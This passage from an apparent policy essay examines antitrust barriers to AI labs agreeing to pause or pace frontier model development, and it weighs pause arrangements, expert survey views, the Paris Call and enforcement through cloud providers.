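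Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a group of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. A lab could reply that the engineers' clients chose whom to hire, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument, but the lab would still face years of litigation, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal agencies didn't.

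The risk depends on how labs arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the problem. Felstead compares several versions:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | What would keep labs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Public pressure |
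| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a formal pact, but still real | The auditor's tests and decisions |
| The labs sign a pact with each other | High | Commitments, inspections and penalties |
| Congress requires the pause | Largely removed | The law |

As the table shows, inspections and penalties make cheating less attractive to the labs, but they also give a plaintiff clear evidence of an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to challenge in court, but the labs could break it much more easily.

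The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether labs need special protection to slow down together. It published a selection of their answers, without names, in *AI & Antitrust* on November 17, 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One suggested that the Justice Department respond quickly to requests for business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

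Several respondents feared the consequences of an exemption. One recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another doubted, given the engineers' case, that the agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to change. One expert wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Because the Chamber chose the experts, their answers are a poor measure of opinion among antitrust lawyers, though they offer a useful range of arguments.

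In Lawfare that March, Felstead had also argued for guidance from federal agencies, which could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the FTC have since opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. But guidance wouldn't stop consumers from suing, as the Buist plaintiffs did. It would also reassure labs more about research and testing than about an actual limit on models.

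Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks between labs until Washington offers better leadership. Their objection applies more strongly to a broad exemption, which could protect an ordinary cartel, than to a government rule that sets the pace itself and leaves labs nothing to negotiate.

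By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. A law would solve most of the antitrust problem because obeying a law isn't conspiring with competitors. It could also bind a lab that preferred to keep racing, which no voluntary agreement can do. But Felstead had judged in June that Congress was unlikely to act soon.

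### Who signed the Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A lab that secretly trained a stronger model would not obviously break any of these promises, so the Paris Call does little to solve the problem in the repeated game. Google's absence also shows that informal support does not guarantee a commitment. Hassabis had agreed with Amodei in September, but two months later Google did not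 join the Paris Call, which was much less demanding.

### What a cloud company could enforce

Platform firms could try to enforce a slowdown that the labs couldn't arrange themselves. Amazon and Microsoft each supply machines to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Either could put the same safety terms in both contracts, such as an outside evaluation before any training run above a certain size. It could then refuse to supply a lab that broke those terms.

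A cloud company also has some of the information needed to catch a lab breaking an agreement to slow down, because it knows how many machines the lab is using and for how long. But a lab can use the same machines to serve customers or to train models, and it can make progress by finding better methods without using more machines. Anthropic also spreads its work over several suppliers, so Amazon can't see all of it.

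Existing contracts limit what a cloud company can do. If Amazon withheld capacity that Anthropic had already booked, Anthropic might have grounds to cancel its $110 billion commitment, and would be slowed only until it found another supplier. The redacted parts of the contract may already let Amazon suspend service on safety grounds. If they don't, it would be easier to add safety terms when a lab asks for new capacity.

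Even then, a single cloud company could do little. If Amazon demanded strict terms, Anthropic could place its next order with Google, Microsoft or SpaceX. If all four demanded the same terms, none would lose orders to the others, but that would itself be an agreement among competitors. Each would be tempted to quietly accept customers the others turned away. By the repeated-game formula, an agreement among four equal suppliers would hold only if each valued the next period at least 75% as much as this one.

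Enforcement through cloud providers would also miss some labs. Google trains Gemini on its own machines, and SpaceX owns both xAI and data centres. If Amazon and Microsoft slowed OpenAI and Anthropic while Google and xAI carried on, the main effect might be to change which lab was ahead. Public rules on large training runs, wherever they take place, would cover all of these labs.

### Would a platform firm want to slow its customers?

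Labs that slowed down would probably buy less computing for research. Suppose Anthropic slowed down and spent $1 billion less with Amazon, and Amazon makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of computing. Amazon would lose $300 million in profit. Anthropic would keep the $1 billion, and Amazon's 14.6% stake would give it a claim on $146 million of that. Overall, Amazon would be $154 million worse off.

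The answer changes in a shortage if Amazon could rent the unused machines to somebody else at the same price, because it would keep the $300 million and still gain $146 million through its shares. This calculation leaves out the sales Anthropic might lose by improving its models more slowly. It also assumes Anthropic could cut its spending without falling below its contractual minimum. If it couldn't, Anthropic would have to pay for machines it didn't need, and Amazon would have little to lose from a slowdown until the contract ended.

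The conditions on Amazon's and Google's funding currently reward growth. A platform firm that wanted careful development could make part of its funding depend on something else, such as a report from embedded evaluators that the lab had finished its safety tests. The lab would then have a financial reason to wait, even without an agreement with another lab.

### The danger of becoming a hub

Competitors can form a cartel through separate contracts. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke conspiracy when competitors each make a deal with the same company, the hub, knowing that the others are making matching deals. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), an American appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised such a conspiracy among five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple.

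Amazon would run less risk if it required each lab it serves to stop training only those of its own models that failed a safety test. It would run much more if one lab's failure forced every other lab to stop. Felstead makes the same point about a shared auditor, because one company's test result would limit what its competitors could produce. Unfortunately, only the riskier rule would keep rivals from overtaking a careful lab.

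A shared investor could instead pass information between labs. Anthropic might slow down if it knew that OpenAI hadn't started a larger training run, and Amazon, which supplies and partly owns both, might be able to confirm this. But Amazon could also pass on prices, customer lists and release dates, and a court would want to know whether it had. The FTC's study showed that some commercial information already reaches investors.

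The labs would also have reason to distrust a cloud company that passed information between them. Amazon and Google both sell their own models, and either could gain by persuading a competitor to wait. Cloud companies could instead report each lab's computing use to an independent evaluator with no models to sell, who would tell the other labs only whether that lab had stayed within an agreed limit. This would keep most commercial secrets from rivals and help catch a lab that spread a large training run over several clouds. The labs would still need legal permission to agree on the limit.

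Of the four main platform firms, only Google has clearly taken part in the pacing debate, through Hassabis's reply and DeepMind's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia don't appear to have said publicly whether they want labs to slow down. Microsoft signed the Paris Call and Nvidia was present at the White House, but neither company committed to pacing by doing so. The three firms may be silent because a slowdown could hurt their computing sales, or because they are legally cautious, since the Buist plaintiffs built their case on executives' public statements.
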